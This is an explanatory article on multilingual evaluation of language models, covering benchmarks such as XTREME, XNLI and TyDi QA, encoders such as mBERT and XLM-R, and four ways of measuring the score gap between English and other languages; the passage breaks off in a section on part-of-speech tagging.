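# Multilingual evaluation of large language models: XTREME, XGLUE and the gap between English and other languages

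## What it means to compare a model's scores across languages

Multilingual evaluation means testing one language model on the same kind of task in several languages. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to classify, translate, answer questions or write. Researchers usually compare other languages with English, because English usually has the most training text and the test was usually written in English first. They call the amount by which another language's score falls below the English score the gap to English. People can disagree about the size of this gap even when they look at the same scores, because there are several ways to compare two percentages, and the gap can grow by one measure while shrinking by another.

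### How languages differ

Word order is a standard example of how languages differ. English normally puts the verb between the subject and the object, as in "John read a letter", while Japanese normally puts it last, as in "John letter read". Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, a chapter of the online World Atlas of Language Structures, classifies 1,376 languages by this feature. The Japanese order is dominant in 564 of them and the English order in 488. Another 120 put the verb first, and 189 have no dominant order.

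Word formation varies just as much. English needs three words for "from your houses", while Turkish needs one, *evlerinizden*, which adds a series of endings to *ev*, "house". In *Inflectional Synthesis of the Verb*, Bickel and Nichols count the grammatical categories, such as tense and agreement, that a single verb form can carry. They count six or seven for Turkish, two or three for English, and at most one for Vietnamese. When words have many forms, a test may include a form that a model never saw in training, even if the model saw the word many times. A typical Finnish noun, for example, has about 140 forms.

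Languages also differ in script, which covers the characters and the conventions for using them. Thai writers put spaces at the ends of sentences or phrases but seldom between words, so a program cannot find Thai words by looking for spaces.

Researchers who want their results to hold beyond the languages they tested often choose a "typologically diverse" set. Linguistic typology is the classification of languages by structure. In *TyDi QA*, a question-answering test in eleven languages, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) define typological diversity as the degree to which languages "express meanings using different linguistic devices". They expect a model that does well on such a set to do well on many other languages too, but that depends on how well the set represents those languages.

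Researchers have not agreed on how diverse a set of test languages needs to be. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) found 110 papers on language technology that claimed their languages were typologically diverse, with no common definition. Some gave no justification, some cited the number of language families, and others cited particular structural features. Ploeger and colleagues suggest averaging the structural distance between every pair of languages in the sample. On their scale, Danish is 0.22 from Norwegian, 0.59 from Spanish and 0.69 from Japanese. The paper with the lowest average tested English, French and Spanish, which is not a very diverse set. Benchmarks in general lean towards European languages.

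### How the models work

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of ordinary text, which needs no labels. They hide some of the words and adjust the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that it gets better at predicting the missing words. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples that people have labelled for some purpose, such as questions paired with their correct answers.

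Before a model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. A common English word is often a single token, while the same tokeniser may split a long Turkish or Finnish word into many, which can hurt the model's performance.

The models in the early multilingual tests were mostly multilingual encoders. An encoder turns a text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent its content, and a small added component uses the vectors to assign a label or mark the answer in a passage. The encoder does not generate text. Two encoders that often appear in the literature are mBERT, pretrained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, and XLM-R, pretrained on more than ten times as much text, taken from the web, in 100 languages. For *XTREME*, a benchmark of nine tasks in forty languages, Hu, Ruder and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned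 such models on English examples only and then tested them in the other languages, a procedure called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

A generative model, the kind behind today's chatbots, produces text one token at a time. Testers don't have to fine-tune it for each test. They write a prompt, which is an instruction in plain language, and read the answer. If the prompt includes a few solved examples, this is called few-shot prompting. If it includes none, it is called zero-shot prompting, although "zero-shot" meant something else for encoders. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) used both methods in *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge in 31 languages. They gave five examples to base models, which have only been pretrained, and none to chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions.

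A prompted model's score depends on following the instruction as well as solving the problem. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) set school arithmetic problems in 15 languages and asked for the final number inside a box, a piece of mathematical markup. Native speakers translated the prompt, and any response without a readable answer was marked wrong. The models used the box in 94.5% of their German responses but only 77.1% of their Marathi ones. Some of the shortfall in Marathi therefore probably comes from not following the instruction rather than from poor arithmetic.

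### Resource levels

Pretraining needs unlabelled text and fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and languages have very unequal amounts of both. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages into six classes based on how much of each they had. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, regardless of the datasets' size.

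| Class | Name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Warlpiri, Dahalo | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish | 7 | 2.5 billion |

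Rising Stars have plenty of text on the web but little labelled data. Multilingual pretraining helps them a great deal because a model can learn the language from raw text and the task from English examples. Left-Behinds, 88% of the languages in the count, have virtually no text to pretrain on, and Joshi and colleagues expected the new methods to widen their disadvantage. Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, gives some idea of their position six years later. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It reports that on the Warlpiri pairs, the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability on average. There were only twelve pairs, so the exact average means little.

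A language's resource level does not follow from its number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. Resource levels also change over time, and the classes date from 2020, but researchers still use them. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the languages of 51 recent benchmarks. Researchers who need a finer scale count Wikipedia articles, for instance, or pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

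### Four measures of the gap

Comparing a model's score in English with its score in another language assumes that the two tests are equally hard. We can reasonably hope so for a parallel test set, which has the same items in every language, but not for other test sets. Clark and colleagues, whose test has different questions in each language, warn that readers can't compare its scores across languages.

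The simplest measure, and what people usually mean by the gap to English, is the absolute difference, *E − X*, in percentage points. Hu and colleagues use it in XTREME, with the average over all the other languages in place of *X*, but warn that differences in scores "may not be linearly related". Five points near the top of a scale may not mean the same as five points in the middle.

The relative score, *X / E*, expresses a model's score in another language as a percentage of its English score. AI companies favor this measure. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page, for example, lists its Claude Fable 5.2 model at 98.5% in Yoruba, a West African language, on an exam-style test called Global-MMLU. The page sets English at 100% and leaves out the underlying score, so readers can't tell how many more errors the model makes in Yoruba. If it got 92% of the questions right in English, a relative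 score of 98.5% would mean about 17% more errors in Yoruba. If it got 98% right, it would mean about 73% more.

Multiple-choice tests raise a further problem because a model can get some answers right by guessing, 25% of them when there are four options. A model that scores 50 in English and 25 in another language would have a relative score of 50%, even though it shows no ability in the second language. The chance-corrected ratio, *(X − c) / (E − c)*, accounts for this by subtracting the score from guessing, *c*, from both the other language's score, *X*, and the English score, *E*. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) rescales each score to (score − chance) / (1 − chance), with scores as fractions of 1, so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. Dividing a language's rescaled score by the rescaled English score gives the same ratio, because the denominators cancel.

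A variant in *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly* (2024) divides by ChatGPT's English score for every model. This makes models easier to compare, but a model that is equally weak in all languages gets a low figure even though it has no gap between languages.

The correction can change a result substantially. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares the sequences of actions that tool-using models take when they get the same question in two languages. Correction reduced agreement across languages from 71–73% to 15–18% of the agreement between two runs in a single language. The coding scheme had only five symbols for actions, so even sequences for unrelated questions overlapped considerably, and this overlap accounted for most of the apparent consistency.

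The fourth measure is the ratio of the model's error rate in the other language to its error rate in English, *(100 − X) / (100 − E)*.

An invented example shows how these can differ. On a four-choice test, an older model A scores 60 in English and 45 in language X. A newer model B scores 95 in English and 90 in X.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | *E − X* | 15 points | 5 points |
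| Relative score | *X / E* | 75% | 94.7% |
| Chance-corrected ratio | *(X − c) / (E − c)* | 57% | 93% |
| Ratio of error rates | *(100 − X) / (100 − E)* | 1.4 | 2 |

The gap has shrunk a lot by the first three measures, and a developer could fairly announce that it has nearly closed. But it has grown by the fourth, because speakers of X used to get a wrong answer 1.4 times as often as English speakers and now get one twice as often. All four measures are calculated correctly, so whether people call a gap closed can depend on which one they choose.

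Whether to use the absolute difference or the error ratio depends on what one wants to know. Speakers of X are better off with model B, which gets 10 questions in 100 wrong in their language, than with model A, which gets 55 wrong, and the error ratio alone doesn't show this. But the absolute difference must shrink as both scores approach 100, even if the model handles the two languages no differently than before. For strong models, a small difference is therefore weak evidence that the model serves both languages equally well. Reporting both raw scores would let readers calculate either measure.

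The standard statistical way around the ceiling is to take the logarithm of the odds (right answers divided by wrong ones). Enevoldsen and colleagues use this scale for their arithmetic test, and their findings held when they refitted the model at various performance thresholds. In the invented example, the gap in log-odds also grows, from 0.61 to 0.75, though less sharply than the error ratio. Enevoldsen and colleagues also convert gaps into model size, and estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters performs in Marathi like one with 10 billion in English.

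Low scores can also make the gap between languages misleadingly small. Hupkes and Bogoychev define the gap as a model's score in its best language minus its score in its worst, without using English as the baseline. Of the eleven models they tested, Qwen2.5 72B instruct had the smallest gap, 8 points, but it averaged only 2.5% correct, which left little room for a larger one. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the best average, 34.4%, and a gap of nearly 35 points.

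Scores can also be assessed without comparing them with English. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) divides a model's score by an estimate of the achievable score for that language and task, derived from the average across a population of models. This helps identify a model that does badly in a language other models handle well. It doesn't help when all the models do badly, because a poor score then looks normal.

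The limited number of questions also adds random variation to the scores. The gap between the best and worst scores can never be negative, so this variation alone will produce one. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) simulated tests on ten language varieties and found that a common type of 95% confidence interval never included a true gap of zero, and included a true gap of 10 points only 64–76% of the time. The proposed remedy is to shuffle the outcomes among the varieties many times, see how large a gap chance produces, and report how far the observed gap exceeds it.

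A comparison with English avoids that bias, since noise can push it in either direction, but the error ratio is imprecise when a model makes few errors, which is when the ratio is most interesting. On a test of 250 questions per language, model A's ratio of 1.4 would come from 100 errors in English and about 137 in X. Assuming the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.7. Model B would make only 12 or 13 errors in English and 25 in X, so the interval around its ratio of 2 would run from roughly 1 to nearly 4.

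## 2018 and 2019: the first test sets and the first multilingual encoders

Hu and colleagues assembled XTREME from existing test sets. Researchers had built most of them for separate purposes in 2018 and 2019, while the first multilingual encoders were coming out. The sets cover different tasks. Their non-English text also comes from different sources, which affects what a score in Arabic or Korean means.

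| Test set | Task | Languages in XTREME | Source of the non-English items |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 15 | Translated from English |
| PAWS-X | Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 7 | Translated from English |
| XQuAD | Mark the answer to a question in a paragraph | 11 | Translated from English |
| MLQA | Mark the answer to a question in a paragraph | 7 | Native paragraphs, translated questions |
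| TyDi QA | Mark the answer to a question in a paragraph | 9 | Written in each language |
| Universal Dependencies | Label each word's part of speech | 33 | Annotated separately in each language |
| WikiANN | Label the names of people, places and organisations | 40 | Wikipedia text with automatic labels |
| BUCC | Find translated sentence pairs in two bodies of text | 5 | Wikipedia and news text |
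| Tatoeba | Match a sentence with its translation | 33 | Sentence pairs with English |

### Test sets translated from English

XNLI tests natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In one item, the premise "You don't have to stay there" entails the hypothesis "You can leave". To build the test set, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) took 250 English sentences from each of ten sources, including telephone conversations, government documents and a novel. Crowd workers wrote three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label, and four other workers labelled every pair again. Professional translators then put the 7,500 pairs into 14 languages, including Swahili and Urdu. XNLI therefore covers 15 languages including English, although the text of the XTREME paper mentions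 only ten besides English.

The translated pairs kept their English labels, which are reliable only if translation preserves the logical relation between the sentences. Sometimes it didn't. In one English pair, "upright" followed from "standing", but the Chinese translator wrote "sitting upright", which turned the entailment into a contradiction. To check how common this was, Conneau and colleagues asked two bilingual annotators to relabel small samples in English and French. The annotators recovered the original label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. The similar rates are reassuring about the French translations but are little evidence about the Swahili or Urdu ones.

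PAWS-X tests whether a model can tell if two sentences are paraphrases. The pairs are hard because the two sentences share most of their words. For example, a program that only counts words can't tell "flights from New York to Florida" from "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made the English pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters then judged the results. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PAWS-X*, hired translators to translate about 4,000 pairs into each of six languages: French, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In one pair, the first sentence says Derek must become a vampire attacker to defeat Slovak, and the second says he must defeat a vampire assassin to become Slovak, so the right answer is "not a paraphrase". As this pair suggests, some of the machine-made English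 was odd before anyone translated it.

The other two translated sets test reading. The model gets a paragraph and a question, and must mark the few words in the paragraph that answer it. Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) introduced XQuAD in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. They took 240 Wikipedia paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD, a popular English reading test, and had professionals translate them into ten languages.

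*MLQA* (Lewis, Oğuz and colleagues, 2019) combines paragraphs originally written in each language with questions first written in English. To avoid translated paragraphs, Lewis and colleagues searched Wikipedia articles on the same topic in several languages for sentences that happened to have the same meaning. They found 5.4 million such sentences shared by English and German but only 1,340 shared by all seven of their languages, so they settled for sentences found in four. For each English paragraph, crowd workers wrote a question whose answer lay in the shared sentence. Translators then translated the question and marked the answer in the other language's own paragraph. For a question about when the Angles migrated to Great Britain, the answer in both the German and Arabic paragraphs is the early Middle Ages.

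### Why TyDi QA's question writers had not seen the answer

Clark and colleagues built TyDi QA, which appeared in March 2020, without using translation. They showed native speakers the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write a question that the snippet didn't answer and that they wanted answered. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet, so someone who read that an apple is a fruit might ask what disease Steve Jobs died of. The researchers then searched the Wikipedia in that language, took the top article, and asked annotators to mark an answer if there was one. A Bengali speaker asked what sapodilla tastes like, and an English test is unlikely to have mentioned this fruit.

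Clark and colleagues hid the answer from TyDi QA's question writers because people who can see the answer tend to reuse its words and grammar, so a model can find the right place by matching words without understanding much. XQuAD's questions came from SQuAD, where the writers had seen the answer, and its translators saw the question and paragraph together, which could bring the wording even closer. Clark and colleagues counted how many words each question shared with the 200 characters around its answer. The English items shared an average of 1.52 words in XQuAD, 0.91 in MLQA and 0.38 in TyDi QA. In Russian, the averages were 1.13 for XQuAD and 0.16 for TyDi QA.

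Grammar explains some of the low Russian figure. When a Russian asks how far Uranus is from Earth, the planets' names have different endings than in a sentence giving the distance "between Uranus and Earth", so a program looking for identical words finds neither name. Translated questions would have the same problem, however, so the difference between XQuAD and TyDi QA in Russian must come mostly from how people wrote the questions.

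XTREME uses an easier version of TyDi QA, in which the model receives only the paragraph that contains the answer instead of the whole article. This version leaves out unanswerable questions. It also leaves out Thai and Japanese, two of the languages whose writing differs most from English, because some existing software couldn't handle text without spaces between words.

### Labelling words and matching sentences

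Two of the XTREME tasks require a label for every word. The first uses data from Universal Dependencies, a community project whose contributors annotate sentences in many languages under one grammatical scheme. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes collections for 90 languages. Each word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. In "John read a letter", the tags are proper noun, verb, determiner and noun. Because the tags are the same in every language, a model can learn them from English sentences and apply them to Hindi ones.

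WikiANN tests whether a model can find and classify names. In a sentence such as "Thomas Wright Hill married Sarah Lea in Birmingham", the model should mark two people and one place, including where each name begins and ends. A program, rather than human annotators, inferred the labels from links between Wikipedia pages and from a database of facts about them. This allowed the collection to reach 282 languages, but it also made some of the "correct" answers wrong. The version in XTREME follows *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER* (2019), which rebalanced the data because some kinds of name were far more common than others. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) points out that people use the name WikiANN for both the full collection and a smaller version with fixed training and test portions in 176 languages.

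The last two sets need no fine-tuning. In Tatoeba, the model turns every sentence into a vector, and a program pairs each sentence with the one in the other language whose vector points in the most similar direction. Given the German "Ich habe Hunger", the program should pick "I'm hungry" out of up to 1,000 English candidates. BUCC, which came from a series of workshops, provides two bodies of text, one in English and one in another language, that are comparable but not translations of each other. The task is to find the pairs of sentences that do match, and an English sentence may have no counterpart in the other language.

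### mBERT, XLM and XLM-R

All three encoders descend from BERT, an English model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced in October 2018. Lample and Conneau (2019), in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, describe step by step how XLM learned to predict hidden words, and the others differ only in details:

1. Choose a language, take a stretch of 256 tokens from its text, and pick 15% of the tokens at random, which is about 38.
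2. Replace 80% of the picked tokens with a marker that means "hidden" and 10% with random tokens, and leave the last 10% as they are.
3. Let the model estimate, for each picked position, how probable every token in its vocabulary is, using the words on both sides.
4. Adjust the model's parameters so that the original tokens become more probable, then repeat with more text, often in another language.

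All the languages share one vocabulary and one set of parameters. English has far more text than Swahili, so sampling languages in proportion to their text would give the model little training on Swahili. Lample and Conneau therefore raise each language's share of the text, *p*, to a power α below 1 and rescale the results to add up to 1. If two languages have 99% and 1% of the text, the smaller one gets about 4% of the training batches with XLM's α of 0.7 and about 20% with the 0.3 chosen for XLM-R.

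| Model | Training text | Languages | Parameters | Average XNLI accuracy, fine-tuned on English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT (2018) | Wikipedia | 104 | 179 million | 66.3% |
| XLM (January 2019) | Wikipedia | 15 | 249 million | 71.5% |
| XLM-R (November 2019) | Common Crawl | 100 | 550 million | 80.9% |

Lample and Conneau trained the first XLM on only the 15 languages of XNLI, and XTREME later used a version trained on 100. They also tried a second kind of training, in which they paired each sentence with its translation and hid words in both. The model could then use a French sentence, for example, to predict a word missing from the English one. This raised the XNLI average to 75.1%, but it required translated text, which many languages lack.

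XLM-R was again trained on plain text, but on much more of it. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, filtered over two terabytes of text from the web, using one snapshot of Common Crawl for English and twelve for the other languages. XLM-R's accuracy on XNLI was 15.7 points higher than that of earlier XLM models in Swahili and 11.4 points higher in Urdu. XLM-R was also larger and had trained for longer, so these gains alone don't show how much the extra text contributed. But in a separate comparison of models with the same architecture, those trained on Common Crawl did clearly better than those trained on Wikipedia, especially in low-resource languages. Using a larger model also helped offset the loss in performance from training one model on many languages.

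### Transfer without translations

mBERT's training data covered 104 languages but included no dictionaries or translated sentences, so nothing in it linked the English "dog" to the German "Hund". Researchers had reason to expect that the model would learn each language separately and that a skill learned in one would not transfer to the others.

*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) tested this by fine-tuning mBERT on part-of-speech tags in one language and evaluating it in another, using 41 languages from Universal Dependencies. After training on Urdu tags alone, mBERT labelled 91.1% of Hindi words correctly, against 97.1% after training on Hindi itself. Hindi and Urdu have very similar grammar, but Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so none of the tagged training words were in the script of the test. Accuracy was 87.1% from English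 to Bulgarian, which also use different scripts, but only 49.4% from English to Japanese.

One possible explanation was that mBERT only recognised fragments shared between languages, since names and international words look alike in many of them. Pires and colleagues tested this on name recognition in 16 languages, with the English-only BERT as a control. They scored both models by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of real names found. English BERT scored close to zero for pairs of languages in different scripts, while mBERT scored between 40 and 70 even when the two languages shared almost no fragments.

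They also found that the model represented whole sentences similarly across languages. They took 5,000 sentence pairs, computed the average shift from the English vectors to the German ones, and added it to each English vector. The German sentence nearest to the result was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. Tatoeba and BUCC rely on the same property, although their programs compare the vectors without correcting for the shift.

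The Japanese result suggested that word order matters, so Pires and colleagues grouped the languages by word order to check. Models that had learned from a language with English word order averaged 81.6% in other languages with that order, but 66.5% in languages that put the verb last. They concluded that transfer works best between languages with the same order. Their figures support this only for models that had learned from a language with English order. Models that had learned from a verb-last language averaged 64.2% in other verb-last languages and 64.0% in languages with English order. Nearly all the languages in the English-order group are European, while the verb-last group ranges from Basque to Tamil, so kinship and similar vocabulary may explain some of the apparent effect of word order.

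Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, ran a broader test at about the same time. They fine-tuned mBERT in English on five tasks, tested it in 38 other languages, and compared it with the best published transfer methods. At recognising names in Dutch, Spanish and German, mBERT averaged an F1 of 74.0, against 67.1 for the previous best method. On XNLI it scored 66.3%, above an older system trained on translated sentences (65.6%) but below one trained on 223 million translated sentence pairs (70.2%). XLM then beat the higher-scoring system without using translations.

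Transfer from English worked, which was a surprise, but the gap to English was still large. On XNLI, mBERT scored 82.1% in English and an average of 65.2% in the other 14 languages, a gap of about 17 points. In Swahili it scored 50.4%. Guessing among the three labels would score 33%, so mBERT's margin over chance in Swahili was only about 35% of its margin in English. Yang and colleagues found similar unevenness on PAWS-X, where mBERT scored 93.5% in English, between 82% and 86% in the three other European languages, and between 70% and 76% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Machine-translating the English training pairs into each language raised the average for these six languages from 78.6% to 84.2%, so mBERT's own transfer was convenient but not yet the best method.

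It was less clear why transfer worked. Pires and colleagues guessed that tokens found in every language, such as numbers and web addresses, lead the model to represent the languages in similar ways. Artetxe and colleagues tested this by giving two languages separate vocabularies, apart from a few technical markers, and never training the model on both at once. They trained a model on English only, froze everything except the table that gives each token its initial vector, and learned a new table for the second language from ordinary text in that language. They then fine-tuned the English model on an English task and swapped in the new table. On XNLI it averaged 70.0%, only 1.1 points below the comparable model trained on both languages together. Shared tokens may still help, but transfer doesn't depend on them. Much of what a model learns from English text seems to be usable for other languages.

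### Why the results were hard to compare

By the end of 2019 it was clear that transfer worked, but not which model did it best. The answer could depend on the task, so a paper that reported results on only one could mislead. Artetxe and colleagues compared a multilingual encoder with an older approach that first aligns the word vectors of different languages. The older approach won by 82.3% to 80.4% on MLDoc, a test that sorts news articles into four topics, but lost by 60.1% to 70.5% on XNLI. Artetxe and colleagues suspected that a few keywords are enough to recognise the topic of a news article.

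Published scores for the same model on the same test could differ. Lample and Conneau list mBERT at 63.8% in Chinese on XNLI, while Wu and Dredze measured 69.3%. The likely reason is that mBERT had two releases. The model-hosting company Hugging Face lists one with 102 languages, and Wu and Dredze used the one with 104.

Researchers also chose their final model in different ways. Wu and Dredze picked the version of mBERT that did best on English practice items, as a strict test of transfer requires. The 71.5% for XLM comes from picking the best version separately for each language, using practice items in that language. Conneau and colleagues found that using a single version for all languages instead lowered the score by 0.6 points. That difference is too small to explain XLM's five-point lead over mBERT, but researchers at the time sometimes claimed progress on smaller ones. XLM also had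 the advantage of having trained only on the 15 languages in the test.

Finally, the tests covered different languages. English is the only language in all four of XNLI, PAWS-X, MLQA and TyDi QA. PAWS-X includes Korean but not Arabic, and MLQA does the reverse, so a model could look more multilingual on one test than on another without any difference in ability. Most of the languages that mBERT had learned were in none of the four. In their follow-up paper, *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, Wu and Dredze noted that evaluations so far had concentrated on high-resource languages and covered only a third of mBERT's languages.

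## XTREME: nine tasks in forty languages, March 2020

In March 2020 Hu and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, Google Research and DeepMind, combined the nine test sets into XTREME (Cross-lingual TRansfer Evaluation of Multilingual Encoders), a single benchmark with one set of rules. The first results showed again that a model's rank can depend on the task. The version of XLM trained on 100 languages scored higher than mBERT on XNLI, with 69.1% against 65.4%, but averaged lower over all nine tasks, with 55.5 against 59.6.

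### Choosing the tasks and languages

Hu and colleagues wanted tasks on which models still performed worse than people, and which together tested how models handle words, phrases and whole sentences. They also wanted researchers with modest budgets to be able to take part, so training a model for a task had to take less than a day on a single graphics processor. Every dataset needed a licence that allowed reuse and redistribution.

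XTREME draws its forty languages from the 100 Wikipedias with the most articles in December 2019. It includes every one of those languages that appeared in at least three of the component datasets, 19 by the paper's count, most of them Indo-European or major world languages. The other 21 appeared in at least one dataset and came from less represented families, with two per family where possible. The forty span 12 families, plus Basque and Korean, which the benchmark treats as having no relatives. Sixteen are Indo-European, only two (Swahili and Yoruba) are Niger-Congo, and none is indigenous to the Americas.

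Choosing from the largest Wikipedias also excluded nearly all the languages with the least text. Yoruba has the smallest Wikipedia of the forty, with about 30,000 articles against 6 million in English, but even that is far more than there is in the languages Joshi and colleagues call Left-Behinds. Some of the languages that qualified are tested on few tasks. German and Mandarin are in eight of the nine, Yoruba is only in tagging and name recognition, and Burmese is only in name recognition.

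### The rules

XTREME lets developers pretrain a model on any text but asks them to disclose it. When fine-tuning, the only labelled data they should use for a task is the English examples provided, which range from 392,702 sentence pairs for XNLI to 3,696 questions for TyDi QA. Hu and colleagues chose English because many tasks had training data only in that language, and because developers then have to train once per task rather than once per language. They knew that English isn't always the best language to transfer from.

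XTREME also asked developers to choose training settings using English practice items only, which makes scores unstable. *Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's accuracy in other languages varies greatly between fine-tuning runs, and even between points in the same run, while its English accuracy often doesn't show which version is better. Published mBERT scores on MLDoc, the news-topic test, differed by as much as 17 points across four papers. The paper recommends also reporting, as an upper bound, the score of the version that does best on practice items in the target language. XTREME didn't require this, so a difference of a point or two between models may mean little.

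### The average score and the first results

The score for a task is the plain average over its languages, including English where the task has an English test. The three reading tasks use both exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. XTREME averages these two measures to score each reading task. The overall score is the average of the nine task scores.

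Each task counts for one ninth of the overall score, however many languages it covers, so languages have very different weights. German accounts for about 9% of the score, partly because it is one of only four languages paired with English in BUCC, while Burmese accounts for 0.3%. If XLM-R's score on Burmese fell to zero, its average would fall by about 0.15 points.

| Task | Measure | mBERT | XLM-R Large | Human estimate |
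|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | Accuracy | 65.4 | 79.2 | 92.8 |
| PAWS-X | Accuracy | 81.9 | 86.4 | 97.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | F1 | 70.3 | 72.6 | 97.0 |
| Name recognition | F1 | 62.2 | 65.4 | none |
| XQuAD | F1 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 91.2 |
| MLQA | F1 | 61.4 | 71.6 | 91.2 |
| TyDi QA | F1 | 59.7 | 65.1 | 90.1 |
| BUCC | F1 | 56.7 | 66.0 | none |
| Tatoeba | Accuracy | 38.7 | 57.3 | none |
| Average of the nine tasks | | 59.6 | 68.1 | |

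XLM-R did best overall and beat mBERT on every task, though by only 2 or 3 points in tagging and name recognition. The encoder from a Google translation system trained on translated text in 103 languages averaged 59.3, about the same as mBERT.

Most of the human performance estimates come from English data. For example, Hu and colleagues took the XNLI estimate from the English dataset that XNLI is based on, and used the SQuAD estimate for both XQuAD and MLQA. They had no figure for how well Swahili speakers do on XNLI's Swahili items, and translation may have spoiled some of those items. Name recognition has no human estimate because a program produced the labels. The two retrieval tasks have none because a person would take too long to search thousands of sentences for a translation.

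Google Research's XTREME leaderboard lists an overall human score of 93.3, and Ruder, Constant and colleagues (2021), in *XTREME-R*, put the gap between people and XLM-R at roughly 25 points. But the human score excludes named entity recognition and retrieval, where XLM-R's scores are low. On the tasks with human estimates, XLM-R averages about 72.5, so the gap is nearer 21 points. The gap was already much smaller in English, where XLM-R scored 88.7% on XNLI, 4 points below the human estimate, and 96.1% on part-of-speech tagging, less than a point below.

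The retrieval scores also depend heavily on how the tester extracts a vector for each sentence. mBERT has 12 layers, each of which produces its own vectors. On the German part of BUCC, it scored an F1 of 64.3 when the tester averaged the word vectors from the eighth layer, but only 3.9 when the tester used the last layer's vector for the marker at the start of the sentence.

### The gap to English

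The gaps below come from Hu and colleagues, who used exact match for the reading tasks.

| Task | Gap, mBERT | Gap, XLM-R | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 16.5 | 10.2 | 38% |
| PAWS-X | 14.1 | 9.7 | 31% |
| XQuAD | 25.0 | 16.3 | 35% |
| MLQA | 27.5 | 19.1 | 31% |
| TyDi QA | 22.2 | 13.3 | 40% |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 25.5 | 24.3 | 5% |
| Name recognition | 23.6 | 19.8 | 16% |

(The XTREME paper prints 12.4 for XLM-R on PAWS-X, but its scores for the individual languages give 9.7.)

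The gap in reading comprehension between English and other languages is larger when measured by exact match than by F1. On XQuAD, the F1 gap is about 21 points for mBERT and 11 for XLM-R, a reduction of nearly half.

Hu and colleagues warn readers to take the comparison across languages "with a grain of salt" for part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, MLQA and TyDi QA, because the test items differ from language to language. In TyDi QA, XLM-R got a higher F1 in Indonesian (77.4) than in English (71.5), although it had learned the task in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that Indonesian Wikipedia passages may be easier to read.

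On TyDi QA, the gap between English and the other languages was smaller for XLM-R than for mBERT, mostly because XLM-R did worse in English. Its exact-match score was 6.8 points lower than mBERT's in English and only 2 points higher on average in the other languages, so the drop in English accounts for about three quarters of the difference in the gap. Korean pulled down the average for the other languages, with XLM-R scoring 10.9 and mBERT 50.0. The low Korean score looks like a technical fault, because XLM-R was 9 points better than mBERT in Korean on PAWS-X. Without Korean, XLM-R's average in the other languages was about 8 points higher than mBERT's.

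In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) object that the usual measures of transfer do not separate it from changes in source-language accuracy. They propose a score that adjusts for item difficulty. Across twenty models, it shows clear progress over time but less with model size than they expected.

### Why tagging improved so little

The 17 part-of-speech tags are the same in every language, but the order in which they appear differs. Adjectives usually come before the noun in English and after it in Spanish, so a model that has learned tagging only from English sentences will have seen few sequences of determiner, noun, adjective, as in *la casa blanca*.

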